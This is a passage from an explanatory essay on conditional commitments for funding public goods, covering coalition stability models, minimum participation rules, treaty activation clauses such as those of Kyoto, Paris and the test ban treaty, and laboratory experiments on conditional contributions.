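This result requires both countries to commit to their matching rates. Boadway and colleagues find that an efficient outcome is still possible if only one can commit, though the countries then share the cost differently. In *A Non-Cournot Model of Voluntary Collective Action* (Guttman, 1982), the actors keep their promises because they expect to deal with each other again, and nobody would believe the next offer from an actor that broke its word. That paper also finds that matching becomes less profitable,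 and supply falls, if actors want more of the public good as they get richer.

A matching offer is always proportional, while Heitzig's schedules can include steps, limits and minimum demands. Matching also requires someone to make a contribution that others can match. But under Heitzig's rule, if X and Y each offer to match the other in full, any equal payments are feasible, and the rule selects 12 each.

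Commitments can also depend on other commitments, as in Kalai, Kalai, Lehrer and Samet (2010). According to Bastianello and Ismail, the four proved a folk theorem, which typically shows that almost any outcome can be an equilibrium if it gives everyone at least what they could secure alone. In *Learning to Negotiate via Voluntary Commitment*, Zhu, Subramanian and colleagues (2025) note two practical drawbacks: the chain of promises about promises can go on forever, and the parties have to reveal their commitment strategies to each other. Heitzig's schedules avoid the endless chain because they refer only to contributions. Zhu and colleagues have each agent propose its own action and then accept or reject the combined plan, which binds the agents only if everyone accepts.

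### What the mechanism takes for granted

The rule calculates what each actor owes but doesn't enforce payment. Oechssler suggests refundable deposits or contracts for small groups. National laws are less reliable because a parliament can amend them. *Improving International Climate Policy via Mutually Conditional Binding Commitments* counts the ability to amend as an advantage if schedules are smooth, because a country in recession could lower its offer and the others' obligations would adjust automatically. But if offers are all-or-nothing, the same amendment could cancel the whole agreement. The paper's simulations assumed full compliance, and Heitzig leaves open whether weaker commitments could achieve similar results.

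Somebody also has to observe the contributions. Heitzig reconstructs the package deal from the 1978 G7 summit in Bonn as eight promises. The United States would reduce its oil imports and decontrol the oil price if France cut tariffs, France would cut tariffs if Germany increased its economic growth, and so on through Britain, Japan and Canada back to the United States. Two were unconditional, and breaking any of the other six would have undone all six. But a government can't simply decide how fast its economy grows, and Heitzig calls the concessions somewhat vague, so it would have been hard to tell whether Germany had met France's condition.

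The core result also depends on an assumption about what happens when a group breaks away. Suppose all six actors pay on the condition that all six do, and E and F consider leaving. Under Heitzig's definition, they can expect no contributions from the other four, so they would each give up 14 and get at best 0. The assumption discourages partial coalitions in the model because actors who leave cannot free-ride on those who remain.

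In practice, A, B, C and D could still get 6 each by going ahead without E and F. If E and F expect this, they leave, because they each get 16 by leaving and 14 by staying. In the model, the four can't go ahead because their schedules commit them to paying nothing if E and F leave, and they can't write new ones in response.

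## How large a coalition will form, and will it hold?

If the remaining actors can make new promises after one leaves, their threat to stop paying becomes less convincing. How many of the six actors end up paying then depends largely on what an actor tempted to leave expects the others to do next.

### Internal and external stability

A coalition is internally stable if no member would gain by leaving, and externally stable if no outsider would gain by joining. If members always do what is best for them as a group, those in the six-actor example pay only when the coalition has at least three members.

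- If one of three members leaves, the other two stop paying, and the leaver's payoff falls from 2 to 0.
- If one of four members leaves, the other three carry on, because they still net 2 each. The leaver's payoff rises from 6 to 12.
- Leaving a coalition of five raises an actor's payoff from 10 to 16, and leaving a coalition of six raises it from 14 to 20.

No outsider wants to join a coalition of three, since joining would cut the outsider's payoff from 12 to 6. Three is therefore the only stable size for a coalition that pays. With three members paying, the six actors receive a total of 42, compared with 84 if they all paid.

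This doesn't determine which three actors pay. A study of treaties from the FAO, the United Nations' food and agriculture agency, suggests that differences between countries make it easier to see which will pay, because some gain more than others by joining. The order of decisions can also determine who pays. In *Voluntary Partnerships For Equally Sharing Contribution Costs*, Buso, Di Cagno and colleagues (2024) consider groups of four in which each unit contributed returns 0.4 to every member, as in the six-actor example. If people decide in turn, the first should decline and the other three should join. In the laboratory, though, participants deciding first were willing to join 62% of the time.

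### Small coalitions and large gains

*A Theory of International Cooperation* (Barrett 1998) derives a rule for payoffs of this kind. If paying costs *c* and each payment is worth *d* to every payer, the stable number of members is the smallest whole number above *c/d*. Here *c/d* is 2.5, so the stable number equals Schelling's minimum of three, and a coalition stops growing once it is large enough for its members to gain from paying. Among sixty actors, three would still pay, producing a total gain of 690 out of a possible 13,800.

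The rule gives the smallest coalitions when full cooperation would be most valuable. The following table keeps the cost of a payment at 10 and varies what it is worth to each of the six actors:

| Value of a payment to each actor | Stable number of members | Total gain from the stable coalition | Total gain if all six pay |
|---|---|---|---|
| 9 | 2 | 88 | 264 |
| 4 | 3 | 42 | 84 |
| 3 | 4 | 32 | 48 |
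| 2.2 | 5 | 16 | 19.2 |
| 1.8 | 6 | 4.8 | 4.8 |

In the top row, two members are enough to make paying worthwhile, so a third has no reason to join. In the bottom row, paying is worthwhile only if all six do it, so the coalition needs every actor, but each gains only 0.8 on net. The smaller coalitions still achieve more in absolute terms, but they fall further short of what all six could achieve.

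If a payment were worth more than 10 to the actor making it, everybody would pay without an agreement. Barrett uses similar reasoning to explain why nearly every country joined the Montreal Protocol, the 1987 treaty to protect the ozone layer. The benefits of banning the chemicals were so large relative to the cost that every industrial country would have wanted to ban them even on its own. The treaty's main task was to bring in poorer countries and stop production from moving to countries outside it.

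*A Dynamic Analysis of International Environmental Agreements under Partial Cooperation* (Colombo, Labrecciosa and Long, 2021) traces the small-coalition result to several papers, including Carraro and Siniscalco (1993) and Barrett's *Self-Enforcing International Environmental Agreements* (1994). These papers assume that members choose policies to maximise their joint welfare, while each outsider maximises its own.

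The FAO study works through a version of Barrett's earlier model in which ten countries also choose how much pollution to cut. Each country's net benefit is *10Q − q²/8*, where *Q* is the total cut and *q* is its own. Without an agreement, each country cuts 40. In a coalition of *k* members, each member cuts 40*k*, because it also considers the benefit to the other members.

| Members | Each member's cut | Each member's net benefit | Each outsider's net benefit | Total for all ten |
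|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | – | – | 3,800 | 38,000 |
| 2 | 80 | 4,000 | 4,600 | 44,800 |
| 3 | 120 | 4,600 | 6,200 | 57,200 |
| 4 | 160 | 5,600 | 8,600 | 74,000 |
| 10 | 400 | 20,000 | – | 200,000 |

A third country gets 4,600 whether it joins or not, and the study assumes that it joins. A fourth country's net benefit would fall from 6,200 to 5,600 if it joined, so it stays out. When a member leaves, the others cut less, but this punishment is too mild to keep more than three countries in the coalition. The stable coalition achieves only about 12% of the possible gain.

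The FAO study finds a similar pattern when rich countries pay for conservation in poorer ones. In one simulation, up to 71 rich countries can sustain full cooperation, but cooperation among 20 of them would add just 0.02 to their total net benefit. In another, cooperation would add 1,823, but at most three countries can sustain it.

These results depend on the formulas for costs and benefits. With other formulas, the FAO study finds stable coalitions ranging from no countries to all of them, though the gains are still small when the coalition is large. *Participation Games and international environmental agreements* (Karp and Simon, 2012) argues that the consensus that stable coalitions are small rests on particular examples. It identifies more general conditions under which a stable coalition can be large.

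### What happens after a departure?

The small-coalition result assumes that when a member leaves, the others keep cooperating if they still gain by doing so. Chander and Tulkens assume instead that the others stop cooperating. An actor that left the coalition of six would then get 0 instead of 14. Even if three actors left together and funded the good among themselves, they would get only 2 each. Nobody gains by leaving, so all six can stay together. Heitzig's definition of the core uses the same assumption.

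Ray and Vohra (2001) study actors who look ahead to how the others will regroup. Suppose one of the six leaves. One of the remaining five could then leave too, expecting the coalition to shrink to three, and get 12 instead of 10. One of the remaining four could then leave and get 12 instead of 6. The last three would stay, because another departure would end the agreement. Each of the original six can foresee this, and so prefers staying for 14 to leaving for 12.

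If members have this kind of foresight, a group of six is stable even though groups of four and five aren't. A group of seven wouldn't hold, because one member could leave, knowing that the other six would stay together, and get 24 instead of 18.

An actor choosing between 14 and departure would therefore make quite different predictions under the three assumptions:

| What the other five do | What the leaver gets |
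|---|---|
| All carry on paying | 20 |
| Leave one by one until three remain | 12 |
| All stop paying | 0 |

The actor may not know which of these will happen. If it thinks the others will either carry on or all stop, it should leave only if the chance that they carry on is above 70%. If it thinks they will either carry on or shrink to three, a chance above 25% of their carrying on is enough.

It is hard to see why all five would stop paying, since each would lose 10. Barrett shows that this problem remains even if the agreement runs for many years. Suppose one of the six skips a payment. The others could punish it by paying nothing the next year while it pays alone to make amends, which would give them 4 each. They have good reason to forgive it instead, because they would get 14 each if all six paid. In a coalition of three, punishing gives the other two 4 each and forgiving gives them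 2, so the threat to punish is believable. With four members, forgiving gives the others 6 each, so the threat is no longer believable.

The largest coalition that can enforce its rules in this way again has three members. Barrett concludes that the main obstacle is getting countries to join, because a treaty that can deter members from leaving can also deter them from cheating. He limits this theory to governments, since courts will enforce contracts between companies if their cooperation is legal. However, courts usually won't make a company sign a contract.

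### Why bargaining may not bring everyone in

With only three payers, the six actors miss out on a further 42, so it seems they should be able to negotiate something better. According to the Coase theorem, people with clear property rights will bargain to an efficient outcome if bargaining and enforcement cost nothing. Dixit and Olson object that bargaining isn't fully voluntary unless people can stay out of it. When their model includes that choice, the outcomes range from extremely inefficient to fully efficient. They propose a form of coercion to make the efficient outcome reliable.

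In *Voluntariness and the Coase Theorem*, Ellingsen and Paltseva (2011) discuss two objections to Dixit and Olson's argument. One is that the Coase theorem never applied to goods like these, because their owners have no right to exclude anyone. The other is that Dixit and Olson's model has efficient equilibria, and it isn't clear why people couldn't coordinate on one of them.

They reply with an example that avoids both objections. Two families on an island want an electricity cable. A good cable costs 32 and is worth 24 to each family, and a cheap one costs 25 and is worth 20 to each. If they buy the good cable together and share the surplus equally, each gains 8. But suppose family A refuses to discuss the purchase and offers to buy access later, when the families will split the value of A's access equally. Family B then does best to buy the cheap cable, which gives B a gain of 5 and A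 a gain of 10. A therefore does better by staying out of the first negotiation, even though B could refuse it access. The example assumes that A can't first make an offer of its own, which Ellingsen and Paltseva accept is debatable.

Saijo and Yamato (2010), in *Fundamental impossibility theorems on voluntary participation*, consider public goods that people can provide in any amount. They require that nobody gains by staying out when everyone else takes part. This is stricter than requiring that everyone prefer the agreement to no good at all, because someone who stays out can still benefit from what the others provide.

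One of their proofs concerns Lindahl mechanisms, which charge each participant a personal price for the good. At these prices, all the participants want the same, efficient amount. Suppose that *y* units of the good are worth *β ln y* to a person, where *β* measures how much they want it. Each participant then pays exactly *β*. In a group of *n*, the participant with the smallest *β* increases the amount of the good by a factor of at most *n/(n − 1)*, which is worth at most

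*β ln(n/(n − 1))*

to that person. With two people, this is about 69% of what the person pays, and with ten people it is about 11%. Somebody is therefore always better off staying out. With some other preferences, everyone may be willing to take part, but this becomes less likely as the group grows.

Saijo and Yamato extend the result to a much wider range of mechanisms, provided that a newcomer never causes the existing participants to pay more in total. This condition excludes the agreement between A, B and C, because B and C pay nothing unless A joins and a total of 20 if A does. The theorem therefore doesn't rule out conditional commitments. Saijo and Yamato accept that an organiser could get everyone to join by cancelling the project unless they all took part. But the organiser would need the power to stop the others from providing the good themselves, and nobody has this power over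 the five actors who could still gain 10 each.

The theorems also assume that people know each other's preferences and resources. They don't cover all-or-nothing goods, for which some equilibria are efficient (Nishimura and Shinohara 2006).

Saijo and Yamato (2008), in *Voluntary Participation in the Design of Non-excludable Public Goods Provision Mechanisms*, find that a person will join a Lindahl mechanism only if they expect that staying out would lead enough others to stay out too. In larger groups, that means a larger share of the others.

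### Larger coalitions with modest commitments

A treaty can also attract more members by asking them to care less about each other. In the model of Colombo and colleagues, a member counts the benefits to other members at a fraction *λ* of its own. A value of 1 is the full cooperation that earlier models assumed, and 0 is no cooperation. In the six-actor example, such a treaty would make its *k* members pay if

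*4 × [1 + λ(k − 1)] ≥ 10*.

Three members are enough when *λ* = 1, but four are needed when *λ* = 0.5 and all six when *λ* = 0.3. When all six are needed, each actor is pivotal and gets 14 by joining or 0 by refusing. If *λ* is below 0.3, nobody pays.

A lower value of *λ* helps because it raises the number of members required before anyone pays, much like a stricter activation condition. Colombo and colleagues explain instead that countries are more willing to join because membership costs them less, but every member in their model contributes the same maximum amount, whatever the value of *λ*. If one actor left the treaty with *λ* = 0.3, the rule would require the other five to stop paying. They could get 10 each by paying, so the treaty works only if they don't rewrite it.

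The advantage of modest commitments depends less on this threat if countries can vary their effort. If the ten countries in the FAO study's example use a *λ* of two ninths, all ten can belong to a stable treaty, and each cuts 120. A country that left would get 10,200, the same as it gets as a member, because the other nine would reduce their cuts to about 111. The total net benefit is 102,000, compared with 57,200 when three countries cooperate fully and also cut 120 each. This is still far below the 200,000 that all ten could achieve by cutting 400 each, but a treaty that required such cuts would lose members.

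Colombo and colleagues find that membership grows over time in a version of their model with a fixed end date. Later contributions provide benefits for fewer years, so it takes more members to make them worthwhile. Without an end date, membership doesn't grow. Colombo and colleagues compare the predicted growth with real treaties such as the Kyoto Protocol on climate change, whose ratifications rose from 5 to 192. The comparison is fairly weak evidence for the model, since they assign each treaty's *λ* by judgement and the number of ratifications doesn't measure how much countries contribute.

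### The choice of treaty length

In Battaglini and Harstad's (2016) model, members negotiate how long their treaty lasts. As Colombo and colleagues describe the model, countries pollute and invest in green technology. If a treaty limits pollution but can't dictate investment, countries invest little unless it is long enough, because a country that invests heavily can expect its partners to demand larger pollution cuts from it in the next negotiation. A long treaty postpones that negotiation.

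When a treaty can't specify how much each country invests, its members have a more believable way to respond if a country refuses to join. They can sign a short treaty, hoping to bring that country in next time. They will invest less in the meantime, so the country that refused loses some of the benefits it hoped to enjoy for free. Battaglini and Harstad find that large, long-lasting treaties can form under these conditions, so being unable to include investment in a treaty can help cooperation.

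Members may also prefer to wait before signing. Colombo and colleagues report that Kováč and Schmidt (2021) found large coalitions could form if countries can postpone a long-term agreement and negotiate again. Suppose one of the six actors refuses to sign, and signing without it would exclude it permanently. If the other five wait a year, each gives up 10 that year but gains an extra 4 in every later year once all six pay. They come out ahead after three years of full payment, provided the holdout joins the following year. If they think it will refuse again, they would do better to sign without it.

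## Should the condition name the partners or only count them?

How much a holdout can demand depends on the condition that activates the agreement. The condition can name the required signers, set a minimum number of them, or require that together they make up a set share of some total, such as emissions. It can also combine these. For example, the whaling convention needed six of its 14 signatories to ratify it, including five that it named (Kohnz 2006, *Ratification quotas in international agreements*).

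### Vetoes and substitutes

An agreement that names all six actors makes each of them pivotal, but it also gives each of them a veto. If each named actor independently has a 5% chance of refusing, six actors all sign about 74% of the time, and 44 actors only about 10%. Conditions that tolerate a few refusals do much better:

| Condition | Chance of activation |
|---|---|
| All six sign | 74% |
| Any five of six sign | 97% |
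| All 44 sign | 10% |
| Any 40 of 44 sign | 93% |

These figures assume that actors are equally willing to sign whatever the condition is. But when the six actors needed any five signatures and couldn't coordinate, each signed only about 89% of the time, because another actor's signature might replace its own. Each could then expect to gain about 11.3. If the agreement names all six and each has a 5% chance of refusing for an unrelated reason, each can expect to gain 10.3. Naming everyone is better only if that chance is below about 3.4%.

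Larger groups struggle more with vetoes. *Applications of the Coase Theorem* (2020) reports what Libecap and Wiggins found in 1984 about companies drilling in the same oil field. Four or five companies could negotiate an agreement, 10 to 12 could agree only to ask the state to step in, and larger groups couldn't agree on anything.

Vetoes also let the least willing actor set the terms. *How to Agree Without Agreeing* (van Elteren and Kleshnina, 2026) models a group in which a proposal passes if nobody blocks it, so a proposal can't demand more than the least willing member will tolerate. The paper also examines 366 proposals to meetings of the Antarctic Treaty countries, where every country with a vote can block a decision. The meetings adopted 80% of the proposals to amend an existing arrangement straight away, but only 38% of those for a new one. The gap may exist because amendments are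 less controversial, but a first agreement to fund a public good would be a new arrangement.

A condition based on shares gives the largest actors the most power. Suppose one actor accounts for 40% of the total, another for 20% and the other four for 10% each, and the signers must reach 55%. No actor has a veto at first, because even without the largest, the others make up 60%. But if the largest stays out, the other five can lose only 5 percentage points, so any one of them can block the agreement.

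Somebody also has to measure the shares. *The Axiom of Consent* (2026) warns that parties have a reason to exaggerate their stakes if their influence depends on them, so the rule needs figures that outsiders can audit. Counting signatures avoids this problem and gives small actors as much weight as large ones. That may be why small countries with little bargaining power tended to favour large membership requirements in the survey of climate negotiators reported in *Minimum Participation Rules in International Environmental Agreements* (2016).

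### How high should the minimum be?

Economists call a clause that sets such a threshold a minimum participation rule. A higher minimum means more contributions if the agreement takes effect, but a greater risk that it never does.

Kohnz studies this trade-off in a model where each country either pollutes or doesn't. A country that pollutes does 1 unit of harm to each of the *N* countries, including itself, for a total harm of *N*. In return it gets a benefit of *b*, which may be low or high. Each country learns its own *b* only after all the countries have agreed on the minimum.

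If even the high value of *b* is below *N*, every country would rather nobody polluted than everybody did. The best minimum is then usually 100%, because each country knows that if it refused, all of them would go back to polluting. In a model where countries differ, Weikard, Wangler and Freytag (2015), in *Minimum Participation Rules with Heterogeneous Countries*, also find that requiring full participation would be efficient.

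But the threat is weaker if some countries wouldn't pollute even without an agreement. Suppose there are six countries, each equally likely to have a high *b* of 4 or a *b* so low that it wouldn't pollute anyway. A high-benefit country that refuses expects 2.5 of the other five to pollute. It then loses 2.5 from their pollution and 1 from its own, a total of 3.5, but gains 4 from polluting. So it refuses whatever the minimum is, even though it would be better off if nobody polluted than if all six did.

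If the high value of *b* is above *N*, high-benefit countries will never join. The best minimum is then the lowest one at which the other countries will still ratify, since a higher one only makes failure more likely.

De Meza, Black and Levi (1993) had earlier simulated the choice in *Creating a good atmosphere*, with benefits that could take any value in a range. According to Kohnz, they found that the best minimum, as a proportion of all countries, depended on how benefits were distributed but hardly on the number of countries or on costs. In Kohnz's own model, which has two levels of benefit, the best proportion falls as the number of countries rises, at least when high-benefit countries won't join. So the theory doesn't give negotiators a standard figure to reuse across agreements.

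The actors usually choose the minimum participation level themselves, and some of them may not intend to sign. *Endogenous minimum participation in international environmental treaties* (Carraro, Marchiori and Oreffice, 2009) models this in three stages, in which countries agree on a minimum, then decide whether to sign, then choose their policies. In the model, only some countries sign, and the minimum keeps their coalition together.

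In the six-actor example, an actor that plans to stay out might vote for a high minimum to bind as many of the others as possible, since it gets 12 if three of them pay and 20 if five do. If the actors don't yet know who will end up outside, they should all prefer a minimum of six, because that gives each of them 14, while a minimum of five gives them an average of about 11.7.

Requiring a minimum number of commitments can lead actors to commit but not contribute. Flores and Han (2024), in *Evolution of commitment in the spatial Public Goods Game through institutional incentives*, simulated players on a grid who could commit to contributing and then break that commitment. Players tended to copy neighbours who did better. When groups of five needed four commitments and there were no fines, only players who committed survived, but most of them contributed nothing. With sufficiently large fines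 for breaking a commitment, high minimums produced the most cooperation.

### What happens after a refusal?

Suppose an agreement names all six actors and F refuses to join. The other five would each give up 10 by keeping their promise not to pay without F, so they may prefer to replace the agreement with one that excludes F. If F expects this, it refuses, because it then gets 20 instead of 14. F has good reason to believe that it isn't pivotal, even though the clause was meant to make it so.

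*International Climate Change Agreements*, part of an assessment by the IPCC, the UN's climate science panel, concludes that the threat to do nothing if membership falls short of the minimum is not credible in the vast majority of cases. It adds that treaties usually end up with more members than the minimum. Fear of preventing a treaty from taking effect can't explain why countries join one already in force. The IPCC suggests that the minimum may instead help countries coordinate, since those that ratify early bear no obligations until enough others ratify.

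Kohnz defends the threat by arguing that coalitions formed after a refusal would be very small, so the refuser would end up in nearly the same position as if there were no agreement. If the remaining five shrank to the stable size of three, F would get only 12 and would do better to sign. In a group of sixty, a refuser that expected only three others to pay would get 12 instead of 230. But this assumes that the coalition would shrink. Five actors that have just negotiated the terms of an agreement, and know that they all want it, may well stay together.

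Restricting what they can propose next might prevent this. Van Elteren and Kleshnina consider two members who take turns making demands. The proposer gains whatever the other member gives up, and a member who vetoes a demand loses 0.5. A member will therefore accept demands of up to 0.5. In their example, the threat of ending all further cooperation raises this limit to 0.9. But once that punishment begins, the proposer can do better by making a smaller demand, which the other member will accept, so the punishment never lasts. The threat works again if the rules allow only the original demand or nothing. A large enough charge for changing the proposal can have the same effect.

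A smaller agreement that leaves out F would tempt the other five actors. The six could make it unattractive by depositing money with a third party, which would keep the deposit of any actor that paid for the safety work without all six taking part. A deposit of more than 10 would outweigh the gain from leaving F out.

Three deposits would be enough. If an actor without a deposit refused, the three with deposits wouldn't pay, and the remaining two would lose money by paying on their own, so the refuser would get 0. If one of the three with deposits refused, the other two wouldn't pay, and with only three actors left to pay, the refuser would get at most 12, still less than 14. But the third party must not agree to return the money after a refusal, even though everyone would then want it to. The deposits also make an honest mistake more expensive, because the remaining actors can't easily rescue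 the project.

The five could instead go ahead without F and keep inviting it to join. In *Does the grand coalition form?* (Heitzig 2026), the parties to each new agreement use side payments to share whatever it adds to the existing situation. Adding F to a coalition of five raises the total gain from 70 to 84. If the coalition and F split the extra 14 equally, F ends up with 27 and the others with 11.4 each. All six now pay, but F has done far better by refusing at first than it would have by signing, and the others could have tried the same thing.

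In Heitzig's model, an agreement needs everyone's consent to form, but a single member may be able to end it. He proves that once an agreement covers everybody, it lasts. Such an agreement is certain to form if the actors are impatient enough, or if there are only three of them. For larger groups of patient actors, he hasn't ruled out an endless sequence of smaller agreements that form and dissolve at random.

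Patience makes holding out cheap. If *δ* is how much the actors value the next round of talks relative to the present one, a round without full agreement costs the group

*(1 − δ) × (V\* − V)*,

where *V\** is the total gain with everyone inside and *V* is the current total. With five actors paying, the gap is 14. If *δ* is 0.99, waiting another round costs all six together only 0.14. Heitzig points out that *δ* is close to 1 if the parties leave the talks to automated negotiators that can make a new offer every few seconds. A deadline would help only if the actors believed that there would be no further talks after it.

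### Staying off the list

If an agreement names its partners, somebody has to draw up the list, and an organiser who wants the deal to succeed will leave out anyone who seems certain to refuse. Forethought argues that this rewards actors for not wanting the good. If future minds can rewrite their own values, one of them could stop caring about the good before the organiser makes the list. The others would then pay for something it originally wanted. But everyone else who wants the good has the same incentive, so they might all stop caring, and there would be no deal.

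In the six-actor example, only three actors might drop out. Judged by its original values, the first to drop out gets 20 instead of 14, the second gets 16 instead of 10, and the third gets 12 instead of 6. A fourth departure would end the project, so the last three have a reason to stay as they are. This assumes that each actor can see who has already changed. If they all decide at once, too few may be left to fund anything.

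Governments and companies can't rewrite their values so easily, but they can hide them or create obstacles. For example, a government could insist that its parliament would never approve the payment, and the others might not be able to tell if this was true.

Forethought's remedy is for the organiser to commit in advance to including everyone who ever cared about the good, assuming the organiser can verify what they used to value. An actor that changed its values would still be on the list, and its refusal to pay would destroy a project it had once wanted, so it has no reason to change them.

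The drawback is that the organiser has to let the project fail if an actor has changed its values anyway. An actor that changes its values before the organiser commits can also still hope to be left out. Each side therefore tries to commit first, which Forethought calls a commitment race. Forethought suspects this problem may have no solution, and for now it prefers governments that can tax people to pay for public goods.

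### Four activation clauses

| Agreement | What activates it | Status in December 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Comprehensive Nuclear-Test-Ban Treaty (1996) | Ratification by 44 named states | Not in force |
| Kyoto Protocol (1997) | 55 parties, including industrialised countries with 55% of that group's 1990 carbon dioxide emissions | In force since 2005, but its last targets ended in 2020 |
| Paris Agreement (2015) | 55 parties with 55% of the world's greenhouse gas emissions | In force since 2016 |
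| National Popular Vote Interstate Compact (2006) | States with at least 270 of the 538 electoral votes | Not in force, with 222 votes |

The negotiators of the test ban treaty chose the 44 states by a fixed rule, much as Forethought's remedy would require. They listed the states that had taken part in the 1996 disarmament talks and had nuclear reactors, so a state couldn't get off the list by claiming to have no interest in the ban. India objected to the clause, and India, Pakistan and North Korea never signed. The United States, China, Egypt, Iran and Israel signed but haven't ratified. Russia withdrew its ratification in 2023, saying it wanted to match the American position.

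Nine of the 44 are missing, whereas we would expect about two if each had an independent 5% chance of refusing. Most of the nine stayed out for military reasons, so the treaty is poor evidence about free-riding on payments. It is better evidence about which commitments to make conditional. The signatories have spent more than $100 million a year on a worldwide network that detects nuclear explosions, without waiting for the nine. If they had tied this funding to the same condition as the ban, the network might not exist.

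Each country's share under Kyoto came from a table of 1990 emissions, so no country could inflate its share later. The United States had 36.1% of the total and Australia 2.1%. When both stayed out, 61.8% remained, and any country with more than 6.8% could block the treaty. That gave vetoes to Russia, with 17.4%, and Japan, with 8.5%. Japan ratified in 2002, which left Russia as the last obstacle. In May 2004 the European Union settled its terms for Russia's entry into the World Trade Organization, and President Putin said this could only help the case for ratifying Kyoto. Russia ratified that November, and the protocol took effect in February 2005.

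Russia's ratification brought the Kyoto Protocol's obligations into force for the other countries, but Russia itself had to do little. Its target was to keep emissions at their 1990 level, and they had already fallen by about a third when the Soviet economy collapsed. It could also sell its unused allowances. A fund that weighted its members by size could have the same problem, because a large actor could demand something in return for joining and then contribute almost nothing. Kyoto also shows that a partial coalition can go ahead without its largest potential member, in this case the United States, although Canada later withdrew.

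The Paris Agreement's threshold for taking effect counted emissions from all countries, and no single country had a veto. China and the United States together accounted for about 38% of those emissions, so the agreement could have taken effect even if neither had joined. It took effect in November 2016, less than a year after its adoption. But each country sets its own target and has no legal duty to meet it, so crossing the threshold didn't commit any country to a particular contribution. The speed of ratification is therefore weak evidence about whether countries would accept a costly one.

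The Paris threshold also applied only once. The United States left in 2020, rejoined in 2021 and left again in January 2026, and the agreement remained in force throughout. Under the Vienna Convention on the Law of Treaties, a treaty doesn't normally end just because its membership drops below the number it needed to take effect. An activation condition of this kind gives actors a reason to join, but it doesn't give them a reason to stay once the agreement is in force.

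The National Popular Vote Interstate Compact, under which states pledge their electoral votes to the winner of the national popular vote, needs 48 more votes to take effect. NPR's *An effort to circumvent the Electoral College may be within reach* (2026) reports that Democrats will soon control five more states that could join: Pennsylvania (19 votes), Michigan (15), Arizona (11), Wisconsin (10) and Nevada (6). NPR writes that combinations of at least four would be enough, but this is true only if they include both Pennsylvania and Michigan. Unless other states join, either of those two can keep the compact from taking effect, although the compact doesn't name them.

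According to NPR, the governors or incoming governors of Pennsylvania and Nevada have said they are open to signing legislation to join the compact, while Arizona's governor, a former supporter, hasn't commented recently. Some legal scholars think the compact may need Congress's consent.

The compact shows that actors will make conditional promises over many years if the promises require nothing of them until enough others have joined. But it doesn't test free-riding. Once its members have 270 votes, the winner of the popular vote becomes president whatever the remaining states do. A battleground state then loses its special influence even if it hasn't joined, so it gains nothing by leaving the task to others. It can protect its influence only by keeping the compact below 270. So being pivotal gives such a state a reason to refuse, whereas it gave A, B and C a reason to sign.

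Unlike the Paris threshold, the compact's condition applies at each election, because the members must still have a majority on 20 July of that year. All five states would bring the total to 283. Any member with more than 13 votes, such as California or Michigan, could then stop the compact from applying by leaving in time. According to Homeland Security Newswire's *Midterms Could Prove Fatal to Electoral College*, the compact's organisers hope for more than 286.

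## Do conditional commitments raise contributions in experiments?

When actors sign a real agreement like the compact, nobody can observe what they would have done without the condition. In a laboratory, researchers can compare groups that can make conditional promises with groups that can only choose whether to contribute. The groups that can make conditional promises usually contribute more, although the difference takes several rounds to appear and a computer enforces the promises.

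### Conditional offers against voluntary giving

In *Conditional vs. Voluntary Contribution Mechanism*, Reischmann (2015) put 195 people, mostly students, into fixed groups of five for 20 rounds. In each round, every player had 10 points and either kept them all or contributed them all to a project. Each contribution gave each of the five players 6 points. Players earned 10 points each if nobody contributed and 30 each if everyone did, but each player always earned 4 more by not contributing. Players in some groups simply chose whether to contribute, while those in the others stated how many of the other four had to contribute before they would.

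Groups with and without conditional offers started at similar levels. Over the last ten rounds, players contributed 93% of the time with conditional offers and 60% without, and earned an average of 28.6 and 22 points a round respectively. The comparison included only 15 groups, but the difference is unlikely to be due to chance (p = 0.008). Under Barrett's rule, a coalition in this game would stop growing at two members, but with conditional offers, four or five players contributed in 96% of those ten rounds. The conditional offers don't account for all of these contributions, because players without them still contributed more than half the time, whereas purely selfish players would never have contributed voluntarily.

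In a second version, each player had a 20% chance of getting nothing from the project, and nobody knew which of the others were in this position. Players who would get nothing almost never paid. The rest paid 81% of the time in the last ten rounds with conditional offers, and 53% without.

In this version, some players tried to free-ride near the end on groups whose members had made their payments depend on each other, and contributions collapsed more sharply than under voluntary giving. When each of the five players will pay only if all the others do, one withdrawal cuts everyone's earnings from 30 to 10, including the withdrawing player's.

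The players also didn't behave quite as the theory assumes, since only about half of their offers were both safe from exploitation and at least as good for them as the previous outcome. Still, 14 of the 20 groups with conditional offers settled on one outcome by the end, and all 14 outcomes were efficient. Reischmann and Oechssler report the same pattern in their 2018 paper, but the designs are so similar that both papers probably describe the same experiment.

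When Oechssler and colleagues let players vary the amounts they offered, the results were more mixed. If players knew how much everyone valued the good, almost 80% of outcomes were efficient, and contributions were significantly higher than under voluntary giving. If they didn't know, voluntary giving did equally well. This second result is more worrying for real agreements, because governments and companies rarely know how much their partners value a good. The researchers also tested whether players need two offers each, as the theory suggests. Groups limited to one offer contributed less in early rounds but about the same later, so the second offer seems to speed up cooperation without changing its eventual level.

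### Agreements that need everybody

In *Conditional Commitments and Cooperation in Public Goods*, Gürdal, Gürerk and colleagues (2022) tested a simpler promise on 96 students in Istanbul. The students played in fixed groups of four for ten rounds. Each had 20 points a round, and every point contributed returned 0.4 points to each member, the same rate as in the six-actor example. Players could consent to an agreement that took effect only if all four consented. If anyone declined, each player contributed an amount they had chosen separately. The agreement required each player to contribute all 20 points in 12 of the groups and 10 points in the other 12.

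About 80% of players consented in the first round under both agreements. At that rate, all four members of a group would consent only 41% of the time if they decided independently. Consent then rose in the groups with the full agreement, and 10 of the 12 reached agreement in more than half of the rounds, compared with 5 of the 12 groups with the half agreement. In a thesis with the same design, *Conditional Commitments and the Voluntary Contributions Mechanism*, Kart (2020) notes that more than 80% of groups agreed in some rounds even though players couldn't communicate.

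The half agreement gave each player 26 points, compared with 20 if nobody paid. But some players refused it and paid more than 10 points on their own. Gürdal and colleagues think they wanted to show that the group could do better. The others didn't follow, and the larger payments faded. An unambitious agreement can therefore lose some of the most willing contributors.

Contributions were much higher under the full agreement, partly because the half agreement never required more than half. The experiment shows that an agreement's terms affect contributions, but it had no groups without an agreement, so it doesn't show how much either agreement improved on voluntary giving.

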